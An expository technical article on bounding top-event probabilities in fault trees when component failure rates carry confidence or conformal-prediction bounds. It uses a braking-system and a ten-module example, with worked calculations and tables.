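# Fault trees with confidence-bounded component failure probabilities

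## Fault trees and the two examples used throughout

A fault tree is a diagram that traces the failure of a whole system back to failures of its parts. Engineers draw fault trees for nuclear plants, aircraft, spacecraft and other systems whose failure would have serious consequences, both to find weak points in a design and to calculate how likely a particular accident is. The top event is the one undesired event at the top of the diagram, for example "the car does not brake for an obstacle". The analyst lists the immediate causes of that event beneath it, then the causes of those causes, and stops at failures that the analysis will not break down any further. These lowest entries are called basic events, and each has its own probability. Symbols called gates connect the levels and show which combinations of causes are enough to produce the event above them.

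Bell Labs introduced the method in the early 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile, according to *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), three trees covered the Minuteman missile: one for an inadvertent programmed launch, one for accidental ignition of the motor and one for a faulty launch. A risk assessment of something as complex as the Space Shuttle can use hundreds of fault trees.

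It is less clear whether regulators require fault trees. Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2023), in *PFL*, write that the US Federal Aviation Administration, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the car-safety standard ISO 26262 all require them. Ruijters and Stoelinga give a looser account, in which the aviation regulator adopted a policy in 1998 that requires formal risk management for high-consequence decisions, and its handbook lists fault trees as one of the tools. EU machinery law likewise requires manufacturers to determine and document the risks of their machines, and a fault tree is one technique for doing so. The looser account is safer to rely on because it separates the duty to analyse risk from the choice of method.

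Each tree covers a single top event and includes only the faults the analyst judged realistic. NASA states that a fault tree does not model every way a system can fail, so the calculated probability is only that of the top event occurring through the faults included in the tree.

### Gates and the braking example

An AND gate passes a failure upward only if all its inputs occur. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) gives the example of a site that loses its onsite DC power only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail. An OR gate passes a failure upward if at least one input occurs. For example, a valve may be shut when it should be open because the hardware failed, someone forgot to reopen it, or a test is under way.

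Suppose that two inputs have probabilities p₁ and p₂ and are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. The AND gate's output then has probability

p₁ · p₂

and the OR gate's output has probability

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one input occurs. If the inputs are independent, the probability that neither occurs is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so the output has probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. The last term subtracts the probability that both inputs occur, which p₁ + p₂ counts twice. Failures that share a cause are not independent, and they can make the true probability of an AND gate's output much higher than the product p₁p₂.

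The braking example is an invented car with an emergency brake. A camera detector and a lidar detector (lidar measures distance with laser light) both look for obstacles, and a path predictor forecasts where an obstacle will move. All three are learned components: their behaviour comes from training on data. The car fails to brake when it should if both detectors miss the obstacle, or if the path predictor fails. So the top event is

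(camera detector misses AND lidar detector misses) OR path predictor fails.

The developers calibrated each part on its own 999 held-out cases with conformal prediction, which uses such data to set how large a model's prediction set must be to contain the truth at a chosen rate. A part fails when its prediction set does not contain the truth, and the developers chose a failure rate of 1%. All probabilities here are per braking situation, not per hour or per year.

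We assume for now that each 1% is the true failure probability and that failures are independent. Both detectors miss with probability 0.01 · 0.01 = 0.0001. The top event then has probability 1 − (1 − 0.0001)(1 − 0.01) = 0.010099, or about one failure in 99 situations.

A slower method that works for any tree gives the same number. It lists every pattern of working and failed components, multiplies out the probability of each, and adds up the probabilities of the patterns that cause the top event. Three components have eight patterns in total.

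| Camera detector | Lidar detector | Path predictor | Top event? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | works | no | 0.970299 |
| misses | works | works | no | 0.009801 |
| works | misses | works | no | 0.009801 |
| misses | misses | works | yes | 0.000099 |
| works | works | fails | yes | 0.009801 |
| misses | works | fails | yes | 0.000099 |
| works | misses | fails | yes | 0.000099 |
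| misses | misses | fails | yes | 0.000001 |

The five "yes" rows add up to 0.010099. Nothing in the procedure depends on the value 1%, so it defines a function: put in any three basic-event probabilities and a top-event probability comes out. For the braking example the top-event function is

h(p₁, p₂, p₃) = p₁p₂ + p₃ − p₁p₂p₃

with p₁ for the camera detector, p₂ for the lidar detector and p₃ for the path predictor. The function reacts very unevenly to its inputs. If the path predictor's probability is really 2% instead of 1%, the top event rises from 0.0101 to 0.0201. If the camera detector's probability is really 2%, it rises only to 0.0102. An error in the path predictor's figure therefore moves the result about a hundred times as much as an equal error in the camera detector's.

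### Minimal cut sets

Listing every pattern of working and failed components quickly becomes impractical, since n components have 2ⁿ patterns, so analysts work with cut sets instead. A cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the top event. It is minimal if removing any member leaves a set that no longer does so. The braking example has two minimal cut sets, {camera detector misses, lidar detector misses} and {path predictor fails}. The pair {camera detector misses, path predictor fails} is a cut set but not a minimal one, because the path predictor's failure is enough by itself. A minimal cut set with a single member deserves attention before any calculation, since that one failure is enough to cause the top event.

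The top event occurs exactly when all members of at least one minimal cut set occur. The simplest estimate of its probability, called the rare-event approximation, is the sum of the cut-set probabilities, and most fault-tree software uses it. In the braking example it gives 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101, while the exact value is 0.010099. The sum is too high because it double-counts cases where two cut sets occur together. The error grows as the events become less rare. In an example from Ruijters and Stoelinga with ten independent cut sets of probability 0.1 each, the sum is 1 and the true value is 0.65. NASA advises using a more accurate method when the sum exceeds 0.1.

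A closer bound takes little more work. It treats the cut sets as if they were independent inputs of one OR gate and computes 1 − (1 − Q₁)(1 − Q₂)…(1 − Qₘ), where Qᵢ is the probability of cut set i and m is the number of cut sets. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) states that the exact probability is at most this value, which is at most the plain sum of the Qᵢ. This ordering assumes that basic events are independent and that, as in ordinary fault trees, a further failure never prevents the top event.

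### One basic event in two places

Calculating probabilities gate by gate up the tree is exact only if each basic event appears once. Ruijters and Stoelinga give an extreme case, an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event with probability 0.1. The output occurs exactly when that event does, so its probability is 0.1, but the AND formula gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The mistake is easy to make in a large tree, where the two appearances may be pages apart. Suppose a computer has two processing units, either of which can do the job, and each unit stops if its own processor or their shared power supply fails. All three parts fail independently with probability 0.01. Calculating gate by gate gives a failure probability of 0.0199 for each unit and 0.0199², or about 0.0004, for both together. But losing the power supply, which has probability 0.01, stops both units by itself. The correct value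 is 0.010099, about 25 times as high. Under an OR gate, the mistake makes the result too high. An event with probability 0.1, entered twice, gives 0.19 instead of 0.1.

Simplifying the logic before calculating any probabilities fixes this problem. "Supply fails and supply fails" reduces to "supply fails", and the minimal cut sets become {supply} and {first processor, second processor}. Software can also use a binary decision diagram to split the top event into mutually exclusive routes, so adding their probabilities gives an exact result. In the braking example, those routes are "the path predictor fails", with probability 0.01, and "the path predictor works and both detectors miss", with probability 0.000099. Neither the braking example nor the ten-module example below repeats a basic event.

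### Coherent trees

A tree is coherent if a further component failure can never repair the system. Any tree built only from AND and OR gates on failure events has this property, and the top-event probability then never falls when a basic-event probability rises. The reason takes one line of algebra. Pick a component with failure probability p. With independent failures, the top-event probability equals

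p · (probability of the top event if the component fails) + (1 − p) · (probability of the top event if it works).

In a coherent tree, the first bracket is at least as large as the second. Raising p shifts weight from the second bracket to the first, so it cannot lower the total.

Trees that contain a NOT gate can lack this property. Jahanian discusses a gas pipe with an isolation valve. After a leak, an explosion follows if the valve stays open and a nearby source ignites the gas, or if the valve closes correctly but a relief valve upstream then fails to release the pressure. If the leak, the isolation valve's failure and the relief valve's failure each have probability 0.05, and ignition has probability 0.01, the explosion has probability 0.0024. With a worse isolation valve that fails half the time, the probability of an explosion falls to 0.0015. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that such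 a tree often indicates a modelling error, though Jahanian's pipe is a legitimate case. Both running examples are coherent.

### Chance, and uncertainty about the chance

If the path predictor has a failure probability of 1%, it works in some situations and fails in others, and nobody can say beforehand which will happen. Fault trees combine this kind of chance, which risk analysts call aleatory. The 1% figure is also uncertain, because it is an estimate from a limited number of cases. Analysts call this uncertainty epistemic. More testing reduces only the epistemic uncertainty. After a million test cases, the developers would know the path predictor's failure probability very well, but it would fail just as often as before.

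An ordinary fault-tree calculation uses estimates of the component failure probabilities to compute the top-event probability, but ignores the uncertainty in those estimates. Ten failures in 1,000 cases and one failure in 100 cases both give an estimate of 1%, so both lead to the same top-event probability, although the first estimate comes from ten times as many cases. More precise arithmetic does not help, because NASA judges that the usual cut-set calculation is already good to at least two significant figures, which is typically better than the basic-event probabilities once their uncertainty is considered. Vesely and colleagues note that a factor of two in the result may matter a great deal when analysts know the failure rates to three figures, but probably does not when they know them only to an order of magnitude.

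All three parts in the braking example have this difficulty. Conformal prediction bounds each part's failure probability at 1% but doesn't estimate it, and the bound applies to the average over the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn.

### The ten-module example, and why zero is the wrong entry

In the ten-module example, the failure of any one of ten modules causes the top event. The tree is a single OR gate with ten inputs, so it has ten minimal cut sets of one module each. Its top-event function is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀). Each module has a record of 300 cases with no failures.

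A record of 300 cases without a failure is evidence against a high failure probability, but it does not show that the probability is zero. The obvious estimate is the number of failures divided by the number of cases, here 0/300 = 0. If all ten modules have this estimate, the top-event function also returns zero, which would mean that the system cannot fail. Suppose instead that every module has a failure probability of 1 in 5,000 per case, independently of the others. One module then gets through 300 cases without a failure with probability 0.9998³⁰⁰, about 0.94, and all ten do so with probability 0.9998³⁰⁰⁰, about 0.55. The system would still fail with probability 1 − 0.9998¹⁰, about 0.002, or once in 500 uses. By contrast, a module with a failure probability of 1 in 100 would have only a 4.9% chance of passing 300 cases in a row.

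Practising analysts avoid assigning a failure rate of zero to a component with no recorded failures. In a sample table of component data from the Space Shuttle risk assessment, NASA lists no recorded failures for burst disks, which are membranes designed to give way under excess pressure. The table still gives a leakage rate of 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, with a median of 6.58 × 10⁻⁶ and an error factor of 15, which by the usual convention puts the 95th percentile at fifteen times the median. The table also records zero exposure for the disks, so the rate must come from other sources, such as experts or similar parts. The example illustrates the custom of attaching a spread to a basic event, but it does not show how to derive a number from 300 cases without a failure.

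"No failures in 300 cases" can also describe two quite different situations, and the example therefore comes in two variants.

In the tested variant, the developers finish a module, leave it unchanged and run it on 300 fresh cases without a failure. The module could have failed on these cases, so the absence of failures is evidence about it, and the calculation with 0.9998³⁰⁰ applies.

In the calibrated variant, each case receives a score that grows with the distance between the module's prediction and the truth. The developers set a threshold at the highest score among 300 calibration cases, and a failure is a case whose score exceeds the threshold. None of the 300 can therefore be a failure, and this would be true even if the module's predictions were worthless, though the threshold would be higher. The calibration cases do limit how often a new case will exceed the threshold, but that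 limit follows from the ranking of the scores, not from the absence of failures among the 300.

In both examples, the top-event function is known exactly, but each input has only a bound. What can an analyst conclude about the top event from those bounds?

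## What a conformal guarantee says about one component

In the braking example, the developers have a 1% figure for each learned component. One calibration run supports three different numbers that could each be mistaken for that figure. Before putting one of them into a fault tree, an analyst has to know which probability it bounds and check that the bound applies to the kind of failure in the tree.

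### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The developers use split conformal prediction for the path predictor, training the model first and then calibrating it on separate cases. An older variant, full conformal prediction, needs no separate cases but retrains the model for every candidate answer. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), uses only the split version because the full one takes more computation.

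1. Train the predictor and freeze it.
2. Choose a score that grows with the error, for example the distance in metres between the predicted and the actual position of the obstacle.
3. Compute the score on n held-out cases, the calibration set.
4. Sort the scores from small to large and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = (n+1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the miscoverage rate that the developers accept.
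5. For a new case, put into the prediction set every position whose score would not exceed the threshold. Here that is a disc around the predicted position, with the threshold as its radius.

Suppose nine calibration cases gave errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.3 metres, and the developers accept α = 0.2. Then k = (9 + 1)(1 − 0.2) = 8, and the threshold is the eighth smallest error, 1.4 metres. In the braking example, n = 999 and α = 0.01, so k = 990 and the threshold is the 990th smallest score. If n is too small, k exceeds n and no finite threshold gives the guarantee, so the prediction set has to contain every possible value. Avoiding this requires at least (1 − α)/α calibration cases, which is 99 for α = 0.01.

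The guarantee rests on exchangeability: every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from a single source have this property, and changed operating conditions destroy it. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n+1 ranks. In the small example, the new error exceeds 1.4 metres only if it ranks ninth or tenth out of ten, which has probability 2/10. In the braking example it must take one of the ranks 991 to 1,000, which has probability 10/1,000. The number of ranks that lead to a miss is always

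l = (n+1)α, rounded down,

so a miss has probability l/(n+1), which is at most α. Ties between scores can only lower it.

This argument does not depend on how good the predictor is. A poor predictor makes large errors, so its threshold and prediction sets are large, but it still misses at most 1% of the time. Using 999 cases is convenient because it makes (n+1)α a whole number. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives the gap between α and the miss probability when (n+1)α has to be rounded. With 998 cases, for example, l falls to 9 and the miss probability to 9/999, or 0.0090.

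### Marginal and calibration-conditional bounds

The 10/1,000 is an average over the random draws of both the 999 calibration cases and the next new case. But a car maker draws one calibration set, computes one threshold and sells cars with it. The component then has a fixed miscoverage probability, M, which depends on that calibration set. A set with many hard cases gives a generous threshold, while a set of mostly easy cases gives one that is too tight.

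The marginal bound limits the average of M over all the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn:

average of M ≤ α.

The calibration-conditional bound limits M itself, with a stated confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set:

P(M ≤ u) ≥ 1 − δ.

A 95% calibration-conditional bound u holds for at least 95 in 100 developers who each calibrate on their own data. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that split conformal prediction satisfies such a bound without modification, as long as u is somewhat larger than α. The proof requires independent cases from one distribution, whereas the marginal bound requires only exchangeability. Full conformal prediction has no such general guarantee, according to *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025).

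Both bounds still average over new cases. A path predictor with 1% miscoverage overall may miss 0.1% of the time by day and far more often at night. Neither bound covers only the cases in which another component has already failed. Vovk proved that a useful guarantee for each individual input is impossible when inputs are continuous, because the prediction sets would usually have to be infinitely large. Each of a few categories, such as day and night, can be calibrated separately, but he advises against categories with fewer than about 100 cases.

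### How miscoverage varies between calibration sets

With continuous scores, the distribution of M has an exact form that is the same for every predictor. Pick any probability u, and let t be the score that a fraction u of all possible cases exceeds. The component's miscoverage is greater than u exactly when its threshold lies below t. The threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, so n − k = l − 1 calibration scores lie above it. The threshold therefore lies below t exactly when at most l − 1 calibration scores exceed t. Each case exceeds t with probability u, independently of the others, which gives

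P(M > u) = P(at most l − 1 successes in n trials with success probability u).

This is the tail of a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1. Hence

M ~ Beta(l, n+1−l),

with mean l/(n+1), which is the marginal figure again. The 95th percentile is the 95% calibration-conditional bound. Vovk traces the result to work on tolerance limits by Wilks and Tukey in the 1940s. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, describe the coverage that a practitioner ends up with as a single draw from this kind of distribution. In their example of 30 calibration cases and a target of 90% coverage, about 15% of calibration sets give coverage below 85%, and about 4% give coverage below 80%.

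In the braking example l = 10, so M follows Beta(10, 990). Its mean is 0.0100 and its 95th percentile is 0.0157. The developers can therefore write down three numbers for each component:

| Number | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share | 9/999 = 0.0090 | calibration cases whose score exceeds the threshold |
| Marginal bound | 10/1,000 = 0.0100 | average miscoverage over calibration sets |
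| 95% calibration-conditional bound | 0.0157, about 0.016 | limit that the miscoverage of 95% of calibrated components respects |

The choice of k fixes the 1% average miss rate before anyone has looked at a score, so that average carries no information about a particular component. If 1,000 companies each calibrated such a component on their own 999 cases, about 460 of the components would miss more than 1% of the time, and about 50 would miss more than 1.57% of the time.

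The exact percentile is worth computing because the shortcut formulas are much looser. Vovk's simplest version, u = α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), gives 0.049 for the braking example, three times the exact value. A second version, for small α, gives 0.024. Lindemann and colleagues present both and mention the exact calculation as a third option.

Developers who want a 1% bound at 95% confidence can look for the largest l whose 95th percentile stays below 0.01. Zwart's *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) automates this search. With 999 cases, l = 5 sets the threshold at the 995th smallest score and gives a bound of 0.0091, while l = 6 gives 0.0105. Lowering l makes the prediction set larger for every new case. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) instead uses the Beta distribution to find how many calibration cases a chosen confidence requires. With the threshold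 at the largest score, a 1% bound at 95% confidence requires 299 cases.

All of this assumes that the calibration cases are independent. Video frames from one drive resemble each other, so 999 frames from a few drives carry less information than 999 separate situations. Ramos and colleagues show that dependence among calibration cases changes the distribution of M, so the percentiles above no longer apply.

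### Tested components and calibrated components

The tested variant of the ten-module example instead uses a count of failures on fresh cases. The usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson upper confidence limit (1934). A 95% upper limit is a number computed from the data that is at least as large as the true failure probability in at least 95% of repeated samples. If the component fails in x of n fresh cases, the limit is the failure probability p at which the chance of x or fewer failures is exactly 5%. Any larger p would make so few failures even less likely. With no failures in 300 cases, (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.0099.

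The general solution is the 95th percentile of Beta(x+1, n−x). With x = l − 1, this is the same Beta distribution as before, so nine failures in 999 fresh cases give a limit of 0.0157, the same as calibration gave. The calibrated variant of the ten-module example has l = 1 and n = 300, and its bound is also 0.0099.

The two derivations hold different things fixed. In a test, the failure probability is fixed but unknown, and the number of failures varies from test to test. In calibration, the developers fix the number of scores above the threshold in advance, and the miscoverage varies with the threshold. Vovk notes the same difference between his bound, which contains roughly the expected number of errors, and the bound for a held-out test, which contains the actual number.

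The count from a test therefore says something about the component:

| Failures in 999 fresh cases | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0030 |
| 5 | 0.0105 |
| 9 | 0.0157 |
| 15 | 0.0230 |

Calibration at α = 0.01 always produces the third row, however good or bad the model is. In the calibrated variant of the ten-module example, M has a 5.8% chance of being below 1 in 5,000, whatever model the developers used. A module that passes a test, by contrast, may well have a failure probability that low, and may have had it all along.

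The 95% also refers to different things in testing and in calibration. Suppose a supplier's modules all fail with probability 1%. About 4.9% of them pass 300 test cases without a failure, and an engineer who looks only at those modules would find the limit of 0.0099 wrong every time. This does not contradict the 95%, which counts all tests, including the many that show failures and so yield higher limits. Calibration has no such selection effect, because every calibration set of 300 cases ends with no score above the threshold, and the bound of 0.0099 holds for 95% of such sets.

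Some published safety proofs are mistaken because they confuse how often a conformal prediction misses with how often the system is unsafe. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, criticise three papers that used the calibration-conditional bound to certify how often a fixed control system is unsafe. Their counterexample uses two calibration cases and a score that is 1 for an unsafe case and 0 for a safe one. At the level they choose, the conformal rule predicts "safe" unless both cases were unsafe, in which case it allows both outcomes. The theorem then guarantees, for instance, that the rule misses at most 80% of new cases, with a confidence of at least 64%. If the true unsafe probability is 90%, both calibration cases are unsafe in 81% of draws. The rule then allows both outcomes and cannot miss, so these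 draws alone satisfy the guarantee, although their predictions are uninformative. In the other 19% of draws, the rule predicts "safe" and misses 90% of new cases. A developer who concluded from one of these draws that the system is unsafe at most 80% of the time would always be wrong.

Coppola and Mazo also point out that the developer must choose the level before seeing the data, and that one of the papers chose it afterward. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does this too. Its proof sets α = (x+1)/(n+1) after counting x unsafe trajectories among n, which leads to Beta(x+1, n−x), the Clopper–Pearson distribution. The resulting number is probably sound if the controller was fixed before the trajectories were drawn, but the justification has to come from the binomial count, not the conformal theorem.

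For similar reasons, developers cannot test a calibrated component on its own calibration set. Zwart explains that the threshold depends on those cases, so the failures among them no longer behave like independent trials. He recommends freezing the threshold and counting failures on a separate audit set, where Clopper–Pearson limits apply. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) follows this order in a study of surgical video. It calibrates a threshold to limit how often a model wrongly confirms that the surgeon has a safe view, then computes exact limits from 300 fresh test videos.

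Developers with both kinds of evidence may be tempted to compute two limits and keep the lower one. If each limit fails in up to 5% of cases, the lower of the two can fail in up to 10%. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) addresses this problem for many candidate rules for clinical decisions. It divides the permitted error among all the tests, so the certificate remains valid after the best rule is chosen. With two limits, dividing the error equally means computing each at 97.5% confidence.

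### When miscoverage can stand for a basic event

A conformal guarantee bounds the probability that the prediction set does not contain the truth, but a fault tree needs the probability of a hazardous failure, such as a detector missing an obstacle. The bound also applies to the hazardous failure if that failure can happen only when the prediction set does not contain the truth. Otherwise, the probability of the hazardous failure may exceed the bound by any amount.

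Lindemann and colleagues give an example where the condition holds. A robot has to pass within 0.6 units of two locations that it knows only through noisy sensors. The score is the larger of the two sensing errors, and calibration gives a threshold C that this score exceeds at most 5% of the time. The planner aims to pass within 0.6 − C of each sensed location, so if the sensing error is at most C, the robot passes within 0.6 of the true location. Because of this margin, the robot can miss a location only if the sensing error exceeds C, which is a miscoverage event. C must also be below 0.6. With a worse sensor, the planner would find no plan, and a fault tree would have to treat that as a separate failure.

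The camera detector in the braking example shows how the condition can fail. Suppose its prediction set can contain "obstacle", "clear road" or both. If the car brakes whenever the set contains "obstacle", a missed obstacle is always a miscoverage event and the bound applies. Now suppose the car brakes only when the set contains "obstacle" alone, because the developers wanted fewer false alarms. When the set contains both answers, it contains the truth, but the car does not brake. If this happens in 3% of braking situations and the miscoverage probability is 1%, the detector fails in up to 4% of them. More generally, Zwart notes that two rules with the same coverage can lead to wrong decisions at very different rates.

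A prediction set may also leave out the quantity that matters. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a safety filter meant to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With only a colour camera, the filter let the wax overheat in 85% of trials. A filter trained with an infrared camera as well prevented overheating in all 20 trials. Calibrating the colour-camera model's image predictions would not limit this failure, because the image barely shows the temperature.

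Finally, the calibration cases must match the situations that the tree's probability refers to. The braking example counts failures per braking situation, so every calibration case for a detector should contain an obstacle. If the developers had calibrated on ordinary driving, with an obstacle in 5% of cases, an overall miscoverage of 1% would allow the detector to miss 20% of the obstacles. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, avoid this by calibrating a pilot-warning system only on simulated flights that became unsafe. Miscoverage in their system means an unsafe flight without a warning at least 0.25 seconds ahead, which is also the hazardous failure. The bound is then a probability given that the flight becomes unsafe, and a tree must combine it with the probability of an unsafe flight. They had 50 unsafe flights, so any target below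 1/51, or about 2%, would force the system to sound the alarm all the time. Their method also uses the same flights to build and calibrate the classifier, so it has only the marginal bound.

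## Inserting each component's upper bound into the tree

The simplest way to bound the top-event probability is to enter each component's upper bound in the tree as if it were the failure probability and calculate as usual. For a coherent tree, this gives the largest top-event probability that the component bounds allow. Whether the result is also a 95% limit depends on the kind of bounds the analyst enters.

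### Why two calculations are enough

Suppose each basic-event probability pᵢ lies somewhere between aᵢ and bᵢ. The possible combinations form a box with one dimension per basic event. If the tree is coherent and failures are independent, the top-event function h satisfies

h(a₁, …, aₙ) ≤ h(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ h(b₁, …, bₙ).

If we start at any point in the box and raise the probabilities one at a time to their upper bounds b₁, b₂, …, h never decreases, because the tree is coherent. So h is largest at the corner where every probability has its upper value, which gives the right-hand inequality. Lowering the probabilities one at a time to their lower bounds gives the left-hand inequality. Both corners belong to the box, so no narrower interval would contain every possible value of h.

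In *Fuzzy Fault Trees*, Dang, Peterseim and colleagues (2025) prove the same monotonicity for all components at once. They draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each basic event, and the event occurs if the number is at most its probability. If the probabilities rise while the random numbers stay the same, every event that occurred before still occurs, and others may too. In a coherent tree, the extra failures cannot repair the system, so every set of draws that led to the top event still does.

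In a tree with NOT gates, entering upper bounds can understate the top-event probability. In Jahanian's gas pipe, an analyst who knew only that the isolation valve's failure probability lay between 0.05 and 0.5 might enter 0.5 to be safe. The tree would return an explosion probability of 0.0015, although the true value could be 0.0024. The top-event probability is still linear in each pᵢ when the others stay fixed, so its extremes lie at corners of the box, but there are 2ⁿ corners to try. Jacob, Dubois and Cardoso (2011), in *Uncertainty handling in quantitative BDD-based fault-tree analysis by interval computation*, reduce that number by sorting the events. To find the maximum, an event that appears only as a failure takes its upper value, one that appears only negated takes its lower value, and only events that appear both ways need a search.

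### Interval arithmetic and repeated events

Interval arithmetic, an older method, replaces every number in a calculation with an interval. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], the difference is [a − d, b − c], and for non-negative numbers the product is [ac, bd]. An analyst can apply these rules gate by gate up the tree. The answer is exact if each uncertain quantity appears in the formula once. If a quantity appears twice, the rules treat the two appearances as unrelated. For x + (1 − x) with x between 0 and 1, they give [0, 2], although the sum is always 1.

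Jacob and colleagues show the effect on a single OR gate with one input probability, a, between 0.3 and 0.8 and another, b, between 0.4 and 0.6. The three formulas below all correctly express the same probability.

| Formula for the OR gate | Interval arithmetic | Exact range |
|---|---|---|
| a + b − ab | [0.22, 1.28] | [0.58, 0.92] |
| a + b(1 − a) | [0.38, 1.22] | [0.58, 0.92] |
| 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | [0.58, 0.92] | [0.58, 0.92] |

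The 1.28 comes from using a = 0.8 and b = 0.6 in the sum but a = 0.3 and b = 0.4 in the product, although in a real system a and b each have only one value. Evaluating the two corners avoids this because each calculation uses a single value for each basic event.

A basic event that appears in two branches of the tree causes a worse problem. If each part of the computer with two processing units and a shared power supply has a failure probability between 0.005 and 0.02, evaluating the simplified tree at the lower and upper bounds gives a system failure probability of 0.0050 to 0.0204. Working gate by gate gives 0.0001 to 0.0016, which lies entirely below the correct range. Using intervals doesn't correct the gate-by-gate formula, so the analyst still has to simplify the logic first.

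Belkacem, Lounis and colleagues, in *An Imprecise Fault Tree Approach to Quantifying Reliability Bounds*, apply interval arithmetic to a boiler in a liquefied-gas plant. Their tree has 25 basic events, and its top event is a low feedwater level. With single values for the failure and repair rates, the system's unavailability (the probability that it is in a failed state) after 12,960 hours is 0.0425. With ranges for the rates, interval arithmetic gives [0.0021, 0.23]. They attribute the excess width to repeated variables and propose affine arithmetic instead, which writes each uncertain quantity as a midpoint plus a multiple of a symbol that can take any value from −1 to 1. Two appearances of the same quantity share the symbol, so x − x is zero. The affine interval is [0.0058, 0.182], which is 22.7% narrower. On a second tree, for a release of flammable vapour from a pressure vessel, the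 reduction is 28.7%.

The improvement on the boiler tree does not stand up to recalculation. Each basic event appears in that tree once, so the repeated variables can only be inside the formula for a repairable component,

U(t) = λ/(λ + μ) · (1 − e^(−(λ+μ)t)),

where λ is the failure rate and μ the repair rate. This formula rises with λ and falls with μ, so the largest λ and the smallest μ give its exact upper end. For a pump that fails to start, that is about 0.020. The affine method gives 0.00015, because it replaces the formula with a linear approximation around the midpoint, and the pump's repair rate ranges from 0.0018 to 0.5 per hour. The affine interval for the top event also leaves out 0.0021, the value when every basic event is at its lower end. Some of the width of the original interval is simply an arithmetic error. The upper bound for the loss of instrument air, an AND gate, is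 0.0418, which is more than either of its inputs (0.0204 and 0.0378). Their product is below 0.001, and correcting this one gate lowers the top event's upper end from 0.23 to about 0.20. An interval that excludes possible values is unsafe however narrow it is, and for a coherent tree the two corners already give the narrowest correct one.

### How much confidence the result carries

So far, we have assumed that each probability is certain to lie within its interval. But a 95% confidence limit can be wrong, and an analyst who enters several has several chances of including a wrong one. In *Computing with Confidence*, Ferson, Balch and colleagues (2013) discuss the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance to use the upper end of a 95% interval for a pollutant's average concentration. They find this reasonable when only one variable has serious sampling uncertainty, but not statistically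 defensible when several such variables must be combined.

Suppose that each of m limits is wrong with probability at most ε. The probability that at least one is wrong is then at most mε, however the samples are related. If the samples are independent, all the limits hold with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ. For seven 95% limits, Ferson and colleagues put the joint confidence at just under 70% with independent samples and as low as 65% without independence.

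The analyst can reach the desired joint confidence by tightening each limit. The Bonferroni correction computes each limit with error probability ε/m, where ε is now the total error allowed, and it works for any samples. The Šidák correction uses 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/m), which is slightly larger, but it requires independent samples. If two detectors are calibrated on the same drives, for example, only Bonferroni applies. When all the tightened limits hold, the true probabilities lie in the box, and the upper corner bounds the top event's probability.

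In the braking example, the Bonferroni correction requires 98.33% confidence for each of the three components, which raises the limit from 0.0157 to 0.0178. The top event probability is then 0.0178² + 0.0178 − 0.0178³, or about 0.018. In the ten-module example, each module needs a 99.5% limit. With no failures in 300 test cases, that limit is the solution of (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.005, which is p = 0.0175, and the top event probability is 1 − (1 − 0.0175)¹⁰, or about 0.16.

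| | Braking example | Ten modules, tested |
|---|---|---|
| 95% limit for each component | 0.0157 | 0.0099 |
| Top event from these limits | 0.0159 | 0.095 |
| Joint confidence guaranteed for any samples | 85% | 50% |
| Joint confidence guaranteed for independent samples | 86% | 60% |
| Component limit after Bonferroni | 0.0178 | 0.0175 |
| Top event at joint 95%, Bonferroni | 0.0181 | 0.162 |
| Top event at joint 95%, Šidák | 0.0181 | 0.161 |

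Šidák hardly improves on Bonferroni in either case. Ferson and colleagues consider such corrections rarely workable because intervals often widen a lot as the confidence level rises, but for failure counts the widening is moderate. With no failures, the limit is roughly −ln(ε)/n for n cases, so it grows by a factor of 1.8 from one module to ten and 2.5 from one to a hundred. Most of the 0.16 comes from assuming that all ten modules are as bad as their limits allow at the same time.

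The analyst can divide the permitted 5% error unequally among the components. In the braking example, the path predictor accounts for nearly all of the top event's probability, so it makes sense to give it most of the error. With 4.5% for the path predictor and 0.25% for each detector, the upper limits are 0.0159 for the predictor and 0.0211 for each detector, and the bound on the top event falls from 0.0181 to 0.0163. Calibration-conditional bounds depend only on the number of cases and the rank of the threshold, so the developers can search for the best division without seeing any scores. Test-based limits depend on the failure counts, so the developers must fix the division before they see those counts.

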